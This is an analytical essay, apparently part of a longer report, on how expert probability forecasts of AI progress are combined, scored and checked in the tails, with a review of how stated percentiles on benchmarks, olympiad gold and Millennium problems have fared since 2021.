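The largest regular survey of expert forecasts about AI averages probabilities. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds of this survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs and in which 339 experts took part. For numerical questions, the experts typically give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The researchers fit a beta distribution to each expert's answers for quantities with limits at both ends, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for those with a limit at one end. They then average the distributions, using weights that make the panel more representative of the experts they set out to survey and that don't depend on past accuracy.

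The combined forecast's variance has two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

For A and B, the total variance is 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, and disagreement accounts for 69% of it. Across the panel's questions, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%. On a question with that split, averaging quantiles would discard at least half the variance and make the standard deviation about 30% smaller. This has a large effect in the tails, but the split alone isn't enough to tell how much of the disagreement is noise.

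Disagreement's share of the variation can also change with the time horizon. When the experts forecast the percentage of US work hours that generative AI would assist, disagreement accounted for 35% of the variation for 2025 and 47% for 2030. For 2030, the median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, while the combined forecast's were 7.3% and 34.6%. Including the disagreement made the middle half of the forecast over 40% wider.

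Murphy and colleagues warn that the combined forecasts may be less reliable in the tails, because the fitted curves have to extrapolate beyond the 25th and 75th percentiles. They also note that this way of combining forecasts isn't necessarily the most accurate. The 99th percentile can also depend on very few people. With 339 experts weighted equally, if four were certain that AI would pass some level, the combined chance would be above 1% even if everyone else thought it impossible. Those four might have seen something the others missed, or they might have misread the question.

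A planner can't tell from a combined percentile alone whether a 1% chance reflects a small doubt that most of the panel shares or the firm belief of a few. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting the range of disagreement alongside the combined uncertainty. For the fast tail, it would also help to publish how many experts account for most of the probability above the 99th percentile, and their reasons.

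## Can a stated 1st percentile be checked or rewarded?

Cooke's calibration score counts how often outcomes fall outside an expert's percentiles, but not how far outside. The usual penalty for a single percentile, the quantile loss or pinball loss, takes account of both. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, apply it to forecasts of when an event will happen. For a stated value x, an outcome t and a percentile α (0.01 for the 1st), the penalty is

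α × (t − x) if the outcome is above x

(1 − α) × (x − t) if the outcome is at or below x

Suppose a forecaster gives 8 months from now as the 1st percentile for the arrival of some AI capability. If the capability arrives at 36 months, the penalty is 0.01 × 28, or 0.28 months. If it arrives at 5 months, the penalty is 0.99 × 3, or 2.97 months.

Moving the stated date one day later adds 0.99 days to the penalty if the capability arrives before that date, and removes 0.01 days if it arrives afterwards. If F is the forecaster's own probability of arrival by the stated date, the expected change is

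0.99 × F − 0.01 × (1 − F) = F − 0.01

Naming a later date lowers the expected penalty while F is below 1% and raises it once F is above 1%, so the forecaster does best by naming the date at which F equals 1%, which is their honest answer. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score for whole distributions strictly proper if only the honest forecast gets the best expected result.

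Adding the penalties for the 1st and 99th percentiles gives the interval score for a 98% range. It equals 1% of the range's width, plus the distance by which the outcome misses the range. A range of 8 to 64 months receives a penalty of 0.56 months if it contains the outcome, and 3.56 months if the capability arrives at 5 months. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes a weighted version that combines several ranges, for use with forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths. Errors near the middle usually make up most of the combined score, so someone interested in the tail should look at the outermost range separately.

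Organisers can score an early percentile before the capability arrives. Taggart and colleagues do this by replacing any forecast or outcome later than the scoring date with the scoring date. If the capability still hasn't arrived after 12 months, the forecaster who said 8 months has a penalty of 0.04 months so far. Forecasters still do best under this rule by reporting their honest percentiles, but no equivalent rule exists for forecasts of the average arrival date.

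### A small penalty for a large error

O'Hagan's taxi exercise suggests that many people give the same answer for a 1% tail as for a 5% tail, and the quantile loss does little to discourage this. For example, if a forecaster's beliefs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 36 months and a standard deviation of 12, their 1st percentile is about 8 months and their 5th is about 16.

| Error | Expected extra penalty, in standard deviations | In this example |
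|---|---|---|
| Giving the 5th percentile when asked for the 1st | 0.011 | 4 days |
| Moving the median by the same 8 months | 0.089 | 33 days |

An 8-month error in the stated 1st percentile could use up all the time a planner has to prepare, but it adds only four days to the forecaster's penalty. The same error in the median adds eight times as much.

The careless answer also usually scores better. The forecaster considers it 95% likely that the capability will arrive after month 16, and whenever it does, an answer of 16 months beats an answer of 8 months by about two and a half days. Over 20 independent questions like this one, the careless forecaster has a 46% chance of the better total score. The honest forecaster would need nearly 200 questions to have a 95% chance of the better total.

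### How many questions a check needs

A simpler check is to count misses. For a calibrated forecaster, the arithmetic is the same as for the ECI's record gains.

| | 5th percentile | 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no misses in 20 questions | 36% | 82% |
| Questions needed for a 95% chance of at least one miss | 59 | 299 |

A clean record on 20 questions is weak evidence that a forecaster's 1st percentiles are calibrated. Suppose an organiser wants to catch forecasters whose "1st percentiles" are really 5th percentiles, while wrongly flagging no more than about 2% of calibrated forecasters. With 20 questions, the organiser would have to flag only people with two or more misses (outcomes below their stated 1st percentile), and would catch just 26% of the miscalibrated forecasters. With 100 questions, flagging people with four or more misses would catch 74%.

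These figures assume independent questions, but a single advance can make AI beat expectations on dozens of benchmarks at once. If the misses on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 59 questions are worth about nine, and no number of questions is worth more than ten.

Even in weather forecasting, there are few extreme cases to check forecasts against. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested AI weather models on twice-daily forecasts for nearly all the world's land in 2022. They found only 28 cases in their most extreme category, heat that beat the old local record by more than two standard deviations of the usual monthly highs. Some of those cases may have belonged to the same heatwave.

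### Judging only the extremes

People often evaluate forecasts only after something extreme has happened. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after a trial over the lack of warning before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites this case to illustrate that if the public judges forecasters only after catastrophes, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy.

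In a simulation of 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, one forecaster made the best possible use of the available information. An "extremist" had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast.

| Average error | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible forecaster | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is far worse overall but looks better on extreme outcomes. The problem is greatest when outcomes are hard to predict, as jumps in AI capability are. Someone who forecasts a leap every year will look far-sighted in the year one comes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that false alarms don't harm such a forecaster if nobody evaluates them.

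Forecasts of arrival dates are open to the same mistake. In a simulation of 10,000 product failures, Taggart and colleagues scored forecasters after four months on only the 21% of products that had already failed. A forecaster who systematically predicted failure too early beat one with the same information and the correct probabilities. A review of AI timelines that covered only milestones already reached would similarly favour people whose dates were too early.

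The remedy is to score every forecast but count only errors in the probabilities beyond a threshold chosen in advance. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist had a penalty of 0.575 on this score, compared with 0.018 for the best possible forecaster. However, focusing on the tail doesn't create more evidence about it. In most of their experiments, tests based on tail scores were no better than tests based on ordinary scores at telling good forecasts from bad.

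A forecaster can also get a good tail score mainly by avoiding false alarms. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared two-day-ahead forecasts of the most extreme heat from the AI model WeatherNext 2 and a leading physics-based system. Across all cases, the AI model's tail penalty was 61% lower, partly because the physics-based system predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. In the 28 cases where the extreme heat did occur, the AI model's penalty was 18% higher. A planner preparing for a jump in AI capabilities may care most about the cases where a jump happens, but choosing forecasters by their scores on those cases alone would reward people who predict jumps too often.

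### What no score can detect

Some features of a tail cannot be checked even with unlimited data. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that under any proper score, two forecasts can have almost the same expected score although their tails are completely different. Their proof mixes a small weight of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one. As the weight shrinks, the mixture's expected score approaches the best possible score, but however small the weight, the heavier tail still dominates far enough out.

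Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, and a forecast gives 99.9% weight to that curve and 0.1% to one ten times as wide. Adding the second curve moves the forecast's 99th percentile only from 2.33 to 2.34 standard deviations above the middle. But it raises the probability of an outcome more than five standard deviations above the middle a thousandfold, from 1 in 3.5 million to 1 in 3,200. It raises the expected penalty by only about 0.0003% under one common proper score, which adds up the squared errors in the forecast probabilities at every level. A forecast that gives a tiny weight to some new process, such as AI taking over AI research, has much the same form.

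The theorem applies to features such as the highest possible value and the rate at which the tail thins out. It doesn't apply to the 1st percentile, which the quantile loss can elicit. A planner who wants a 1st percentile faces weak incentives and too little data. Someone who extrapolates from it to a 1-in-10,000 event also relies on a tail shape that no one can verify from average scores.

### Tail calibration

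In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) check the tail directly instead of looking for a better score. They choose a high threshold u and make two comparisons. The first compares the number of outcomes above u with the number expected from the forecasts. If 400 forecasts each give a 5% chance of exceeding u, about 20 outcomes should exceed it, and 40 would mean the forecasts had understated the risk by half.

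The second comparison concerns how far outcomes go beyond the threshold. If F is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than a given level, then for each outcome y above the threshold, the analyst calculates

(F(y) − F(u)) / (1 − F(u))

If the forecasts have the right tails, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cluster near 1 means extreme outcomes are larger than forecast. Both comparisons are necessary because a forecaster can be right about how often extremes happen but wrong about their size, or the reverse.

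Allen and colleagues applied this to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for weather stations in central Europe. They corrected the original forecasts using two types of curve, logistic and generalised extreme value. The logistic curve scored about 1% better overall, but its tails were much too light, while the generalised extreme value curve had reasonably calibrated tails. Anyone who chose by overall score would have picked the wrong curve for flood planning.

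The method needs many outcomes above a high threshold, and the analyst must assume that the tail further out behaves like the part with data. The highest threshold in the rainfall study, 15 millimetres, was roughly the 99.5th percentile, which would leave about 400 cases. By comparison, the ECI has had 17 record gains since GPT-4. The study's statistical tests also treated the forecasts as independent. Passing doesn't prove that a forecaster is well informed, because someone who gives the same long-run distribution every day can pass. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out.

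### Paying for a percentile

Payment might encourage people to think harder about the tail. *Eliciting subjective real-valued beliefs* (Leo and Stelnicki, 2025) uses price lists, which turn a percentile into a series of simple choices. For the 1st percentile of an arrival date, each row would offer a choice between a 1% chance of $10 and a bet that pays $10 if the capability arrives by a certain date. The date gets earlier from row to row, and the person's 1st percentile lies near the date at which they switch to the 1% chance. The organisers pick a row at random and pay according to the person's choice in it, so people do best by choosing honestly in every row.

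Leo and Stelnicki tried price lists with 158 people, who estimated how many of 20 students had passed a maths test. Only 73% gave coherent answers. The others put their percentiles in the wrong order or preferred a 75% chance of $10 to a guaranteed $10. The experiment covered the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so it didn't test whether price lists work for a 1st percentile.

Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones, which can distort their choices. They would take the 1% chance unless the date was late enough to make the bet on AI clearly better, so their stated 1st percentile would be too late and the fast tail too thin. A list for the 99th percentile of capability would offer a choice between a 99% chance of $10 and $10 if capability stays below a certain level. The same preference would push the stated level too high and make the fast tail too fat.

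Paying experts according to the quantile loss may lead risk-averse ones to misstate their percentiles, as Kiefer (2016) points out in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*. Someone who fears a rare, large penalty would tend to give too early a date. Kiefer's solution, like the price list, fixes the size of the prize and lets the answer affect only the chance of winning it.

Neither method makes a tail error expensive. If a price list has one row for each of the next 60 months and a $10 prize, a forecaster who switches at month 16 instead of month 8 loses about 2 cents on average. A $10,000 prize would raise the average loss to about $20.

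People who bet on a distant AI event also have to wait a long time for their money. If the organisers pay lottery winners at once, the lottery looks better than it should, so both prizes have to be paid on the same day.

People who doubt they could collect a prize after a catastrophe will bet as if the catastrophe were less likely than they believe. Someone who gives it a 5% chance, but expects only a one in five chance of being able to collect and spend the prize afterwards, would bet as if the probability were 1%. A larger prize doesn't solve this, because to set its size the organisers would have to know what the person expects money to be worth after the catastrophe, which is at least as hard to elicit as the original probability.

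### Checks that don't need the extreme event

Organisers can test coherence straight away by comparing a person's answers, as the facilitator did in the invented interview. If the answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, though coherent answers can be wrong too. More than a quarter of the people in Leo and Stelnicki's experiment failed a basic coherence test with quartiles, so organisers should expect failures at the 1st percentile too.

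They can also repeat a question after a few weeks in which nothing relevant has happened. If a forecaster's 1% has become 3%, a planner shouldn't rely on the difference between the two.

Changes over longer periods provide a stricter test. Coherent forecasters can't expect their own probabilities to rise, because they should already have allowed for any news they expect. The average of the probabilities they might hold later must therefore equal the one they hold today, which implies that

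chance that a forecast of p ever rises to q ≤ p / q

A 1% forecast should reach 10% at most one time in ten. If ten out of 30 unrelated 1% forecasts did so, the forecaster would almost certainly be starting too low or overreacting to news. The organiser would know this without waiting for any of the events to happen. A single large revision, such as Cotra's in early 2026, is weak evidence of either problem. Her 20% chance of a time horizon above 40 hours rose past 50%, but a coherent forecaster's 20% forecasts could reach 50% as often as two times in five.

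Short-term questions can test a forecaster's 1st percentiles. Fifty questions a quarter about benchmark scores, prices and release dates would produce 300 in eighteen months. If they were independent, that would be just over the 299 needed for a 95% chance of at least one outcome below a well-calibrated 1st percentile. Questions from unrelated fields would be closer to independent but reveal less about a person's judgment of AI. If outcomes fall below a forecaster's 1st percentiles far too often, a planner has good reason to widen that person's range for a jump. A good record is weaker evidence, because most of the questions will probably resolve in quarters without a jump.

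## How have stated tails on AI progress fared?

Public forecasts of AI progress include few checkable tails. Most surveys ask for a median, and an outcome above the median is weak evidence of a mistake. An outcome above a forecaster's 95th percentile is much stronger evidence, and AI capability has exceeded several stated 95th percentiles since 2021.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021, a research group led by the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest to predict AI's best scores on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probability distributions for the scores on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. Steinhardt published the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

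| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Place in the forecast distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far upper tail |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | About 68% | Far upper tail |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher | Towards the upper tail |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Towards the lower tail |

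The best AI solved 6.9% of the MATH problems when the contest began. The forecasters expected its odds of solving a problem to double within a year, but the odds rose almost fourteenfold. The score reached roughly the level the forecasters had predicted for 2025.

A single release date can decide whether a tail forecast fails. Google's researchers published the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts resolved. If they had waited until 1 July, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

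Hypermind also limited how wide a distribution people could enter for some questions. Eli Lifland, who took part, later put the chance that his 90% range would have included the MMLU result without the limit at perhaps 40%. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have exceeded his 95th percentile. Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, faced no such limit when Steinhardt paid it about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026. The 2022 result was already near the 75th percentile of that forecast.

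One commenter suggested that forecasters could have looked at how quickly AI had improved on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, for example, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That would have justified a wider range for MATH, though the commenter chose the example after seeing the result.

Some forecasters did better the next year. Steinhardt published his own predictions in July 2022 and compared them with the June 2023 scores in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH score of 69.6% was at his 41st percentile, and the MMLU score was at his 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. The MATH score was within the range that Hypermind's forecasters gave, but their MMLU forecast was again far too low, even though Steinhardt had publicly called their median too low. Over the two years, three of the four results on these benchmarks were far out in the upper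 tail of Hypermind's forecasts. If Hypermind's 95th percentiles had been accurate, the expected number of results above them would have been 0.2.

### The persuasion tournament and the mathematics olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also included short-term questions about AI. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants gave these probabilities to the results AI later achieved.

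| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Of the eight probabilities, only the superforecasters' 2.3% for olympiad gold is below 5%. If the benchmark figures are the chances of a score at least that high, the three scores were within both groups' 95th percentiles. Progress was faster than both groups expected, but it mostly stayed within the tails they had stated.

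The superforecasters' earlier answers were much worse. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, a level AI passed by June 2023. Steinhardt thinks they missed because they didn't foresee the 50.3% result, which came out shortly before the typical first-stage forecast. Many of them may not have heard about it, in which case their tail was also wrong about what AI could already do. They raised their forecasts considerably in the final stage.

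The domain experts' final forecast for the 2024 MATH score had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. Steinhardt's median was almost the same, at 80.7%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%. In August 2023, Metaculus gave a 15% chance that the score would exceed the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance that it would exceed Steinhardt's. He attributed his wider range to having practised calibration more.

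In 2022, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky also disagreed about how likely an AI was to reach Olympiad gold. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be capable of winning gold under contest time limits by the end of 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. In July 2025, according to the announcement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also reached it, with 35 points out of 42.

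Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had put olympiad gold in the outer 5% of his forecast. If Christiano's probability was exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's exactly 16%, the result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view. Someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one on this question, though Christiano could easily still be the better forecaster overall.

The tournament's results are little help in deciding whose tail forecasts to trust. Superforecasters and domain experts had nearly the same overall accuracy on the resolved questions. The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and the probabilities they gave to long-term catastrophes.

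### A panel that asks for quartiles

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel typically asks for a median and quartiles, so it has no stated 5th or 95th percentile for the capability measures on which AI has advanced fastest.

Murphy and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the median expert expected AI to solve 75% of FrontierMath problems by 2030. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of at least 90% for that date. AI reached 94% in September 2026, according to a scorecard by Todd, a writer who sits on the panel (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Todd had been more optimistic than most about 2026, but he forecast only 32% for the end of that year.

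Progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, was even further ahead of the forecast. In a survey that closed in December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025. The benchmark's problems change over time, which may explain why the two reported scores differ.

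A reader's comment on the institute's post makes this leap look smaller. The set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The best score therefore rose from one to five, but the number of problems solved by at least one model rose only from three to five.

The median forecasts for the longest task that an AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Less than three weeks later, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That estimate was still below both medians, but more than seven months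 of 2026 remained.

These results are evidence against the panel's medians but much weaker evidence about its tails. A panellist with a median of 75% for FrontierMath in 2030 might have given a score of 94% in 2026 a probability of 10% or 0.1%. Fitting a curve to the quartiles would give an estimate of that probability, but if the estimate failed, the error could come from the choice of curve rather than the panellist's beliefs.

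The panel has recorded a 5th percentile for at least one arrival date. In late 2025, the median expert gave a 5% chance that at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees each would be worth $10 billion or more by the end of 2027. This fast-tail forecast about the effects of AI has not yet resolved.

### Millennium Prize Problems

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Todd reports that by October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

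In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel later gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%.

The two forecasts have very different medians but can imply similar chances of an early solution. If the chance of a solution is the same every year, a median of 2054 gives about a 4% chance of one by September 2026, and a 60% chance by 2040 gives about 6%. A forecaster who expected AI to become steadily better at mathematics would have put less probability in the early years, so the implied chances could be even lower.

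Forecasters who stated a probability for the near future arrived at similar numbers. Todd gave a 7% chance of AI solving one by December 2027. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance of AI doing so that year. These figures don't rule out a solution in 2026, since events with a 5% chance should sometimes happen. The forecasters all had the same event in their fast tails, so its arrival can't count as several independent failures.

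Todd says he was wrong partly because he expected AI to struggle much more with new ideas than with difficult questions that have known answers. He also did not expect FrontierMath scores to rise so fast. Such forecasts can be hard to score. Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, and decided in the summer that she had been wrong. When she looked more closely, she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed (Cotra 2026, *Hurtling through 2026*).

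### Three years of progress in one

These benchmark forecasts cover events that a fast trend could produce. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly about a trend break. They surveyed ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would mean an average of three years of progress per year.

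METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a median probability of 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought the most likely source of the acceleration was improvements made after a model's main training, and both doubted that growth in physical computing power would speed up that much.

When participants then assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. The groups therefore seem to have disagreed about the acceleration mostly because they disagreed about whether AI would become that capable. They still disagreed widely about the acceleration's consequences. For four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5% and the experts'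 were all above 18%.

METR calls the results only suggestive. The groups were tiny, the experts were not representative of their field, and participants' answers to several questions differed by factors of hundreds or thousands. Forecasters also had to imagine a panel comparing models from different years by their economic value, because no single benchmark covers such a wide range of ability. Some seem to have understood the question differently.

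The question remains open, but the last two-year period that could count begins at the start of 2027. If 2027 saw two years' worth of progress at the 2018–2024 rate, there would have to be four years' worth in 2028 to reach the total of six. METR's 2026 estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic can't resolve the question, because it covers one company and uses a different measure and a later baseline.

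The estimate surprised people who had taken rapid acceleration seriously for years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called the implied speed-up from AI "very unexpected". Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, said it was much larger than he had expected. Neither piece gives a percentile for the speed-up, so their surprise can't be scored.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

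Some forecasts instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027* set out a scenario of very rapid progress with dated, measurable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they revised the figure to about 75%. At that pace, a year of events in the scenario takes about 16 months.

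The scenario's predictions missed in both directions. In the scenario, AI solved 85% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than they had predicted. By November, Lifland and colleagues, using METR's estimate, had put that speed-up five months ahead of the scenario.

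*AI 2027* described what its authors considered the single most likely course of events, not a percentile of their forecast. Todd notes that the scenario's timeline was earlier than their median. Slower progress than it described therefore doesn't show that they gave fast outcomes too much probability.

Todd thinks AI company leaders also predicted slightly faster progress than occurred, and suggests that readers should have expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months. The leaders do worse on a stricter pass-or-fail test. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as misses both Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by then.

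Fast scenarios for capability have also failed to come true on time. In early 2025, ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour time horizon by about August. It didn't, but METR's estimate for a new model passed eight hours in February 2026.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people predicted AI's scores at the end of 2025. The survey is the best evidence that forecasters' central estimates can be accurate.

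| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey's respondents were unusually inclined to expect fast progress. The organisers recruited them mainly through a newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so people who answered late had already seen the biggest leap. Cotra came third in this survey. A year later, she gave an 80th percentile for the 2026 time horizon that looked far too low within two months.

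The same 421 people were further off on some effects of AI than on its benchmark scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by 2026. A forecast of rapid gains in capability can therefore be right without an equally rapid change in the economy.

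### What trend lines can explain

In the persuasion tournament, individual participants on average failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

That result covers all the resolved questions, many of which asked about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened. A rule that predicts no change does well on those questions but very badly on a benchmark where AI is improving quickly. So the comparison doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted AI scores better than the forecasters did.

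Other evidence favours trend lines for AI in particular. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews well-known predictions and argues that people who took steady growth on logarithmic charts seriously were good at predicting AI capabilities, though worse at predicting politics and culture. However, a trend line doesn't give probabilities for extreme outcomes, and a forecaster still has to choose which line to extend. Todd often placed his early-2025 forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but progress continued along the faster one.

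Todd also misread small scores. On the usual curve for benchmark progress, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of solving a problem. Someone who sees the first rise as a gain of two points will expect the same improvement to raise a score of 10% to 12%, not 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both errors.

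### Narrow tails, low centres or one surprise

These misses may have occurred because forecasters' tails were too narrow, because their central estimates were too low, or because a few advances each caused many misses at once. Each explanation implies a different correction.

Suppose the superforecasters' 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 came from a bell curve for the pace of AI progress, with gold requiring a pace two standard deviations above the middle. Suppose also that an accurate forecast would have been 16%. Either doubling the width of the curve or moving its middle up by one standard deviation would produce that figure. The 99th percentile would be 4.7 original standard deviations above the original middle if the curve were widened, but only 3.3 if it were shifted. Widening the curve would also make very slow progress more likely, while shifting it would make very slow progress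 less likely.

Ranges that are well centered but too narrow should produce misses at both ends. In these forecasts of AI capability, all the clear misses occurred because progress was faster than the range allowed. Progress on adversarial CIFAR-10 was slower than expected, but the result stayed within the range. Narrow ranges could still explain this pattern if the questions depended on the same few advances, because the misses would then tend to fall on the same side.

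Central estimates that were too low would more easily explain the direction of the misses. But forecasters did not generally underrate technology. In the persuasion tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024, by factors of more than 30. The median forecasts from the 421 people who predicted AI scores for 2025 were mostly close to the actual scores.

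The number of separate failures in the record depends on how far they share causes. If the four AI outcomes in the tournament were independent, and each probability was the chance of progress at least that fast, the experts had given all four together a chance of about 1 in 500. The superforecasters had given them about 1 in 32,000, which would make their view of AI look thoroughly wrong. If one advance could have produced all four, the joint chance could have been as high as that of the least likely outcome, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, and the superforecasters' record would look like a single bad miss.

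The evidence suggests that errors in forecasting AI progress often share a cause. One result in June 2022 accounts for both the failed MATH forecast in Steinhardt's contest and much of the superforecasters' first-stage error. Epoch AI links the acceleration on three of its four measures to reasoning models, which also won olympiad gold. Older models of AI timelines shared a mistake too. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes a retrospective on models by Cotra and Davidson, which were close on spending and the price of computation but assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year, when the actual figure was 200%. Over five years, the assumed rate gives less than a fourfold improvement and the actual rate more than 240-fold, so every forecast that used this assumption would have been too slow.

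If surprises with the same cause are counted once, there have been perhaps three large ones since 2021: the language models of 2022, the reasoning models of late 2024 and the acceleration of 2026. In all three, progress was faster than forecast. If surprises were equally likely to be fast or slow, that would happen one time in eight. This is modest evidence that forecasters' central estimates are generally too low, and much weaker than the evidence would seem if dozens of beaten benchmarks were counted separately.

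The failed tails still count as errors even if they share a cause, because the fast tail of every forecast should include an advance that improves scores on many benchmarks at once. The pattern best fits forecasters who had a reasonable view of the current trend but gave too little weight to the chance that a faster process would replace it. Giving that chance more weight would raise the 95th and 99th percentiles much more than the median and leave the slow tail almost unchanged.

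### When AI forecasters miss AI progress

AI forecasters offer another way to test the explanations. The best specialised systems already match top humans on ordinary questions, and Alexander puts general-purpose models only about six months behind. If those systems also underestimate AI progress, a general lack of forecasting skill is unlikely to be the whole reason humans do, and fatigue and fear of looking foolish become less convincing explanations.

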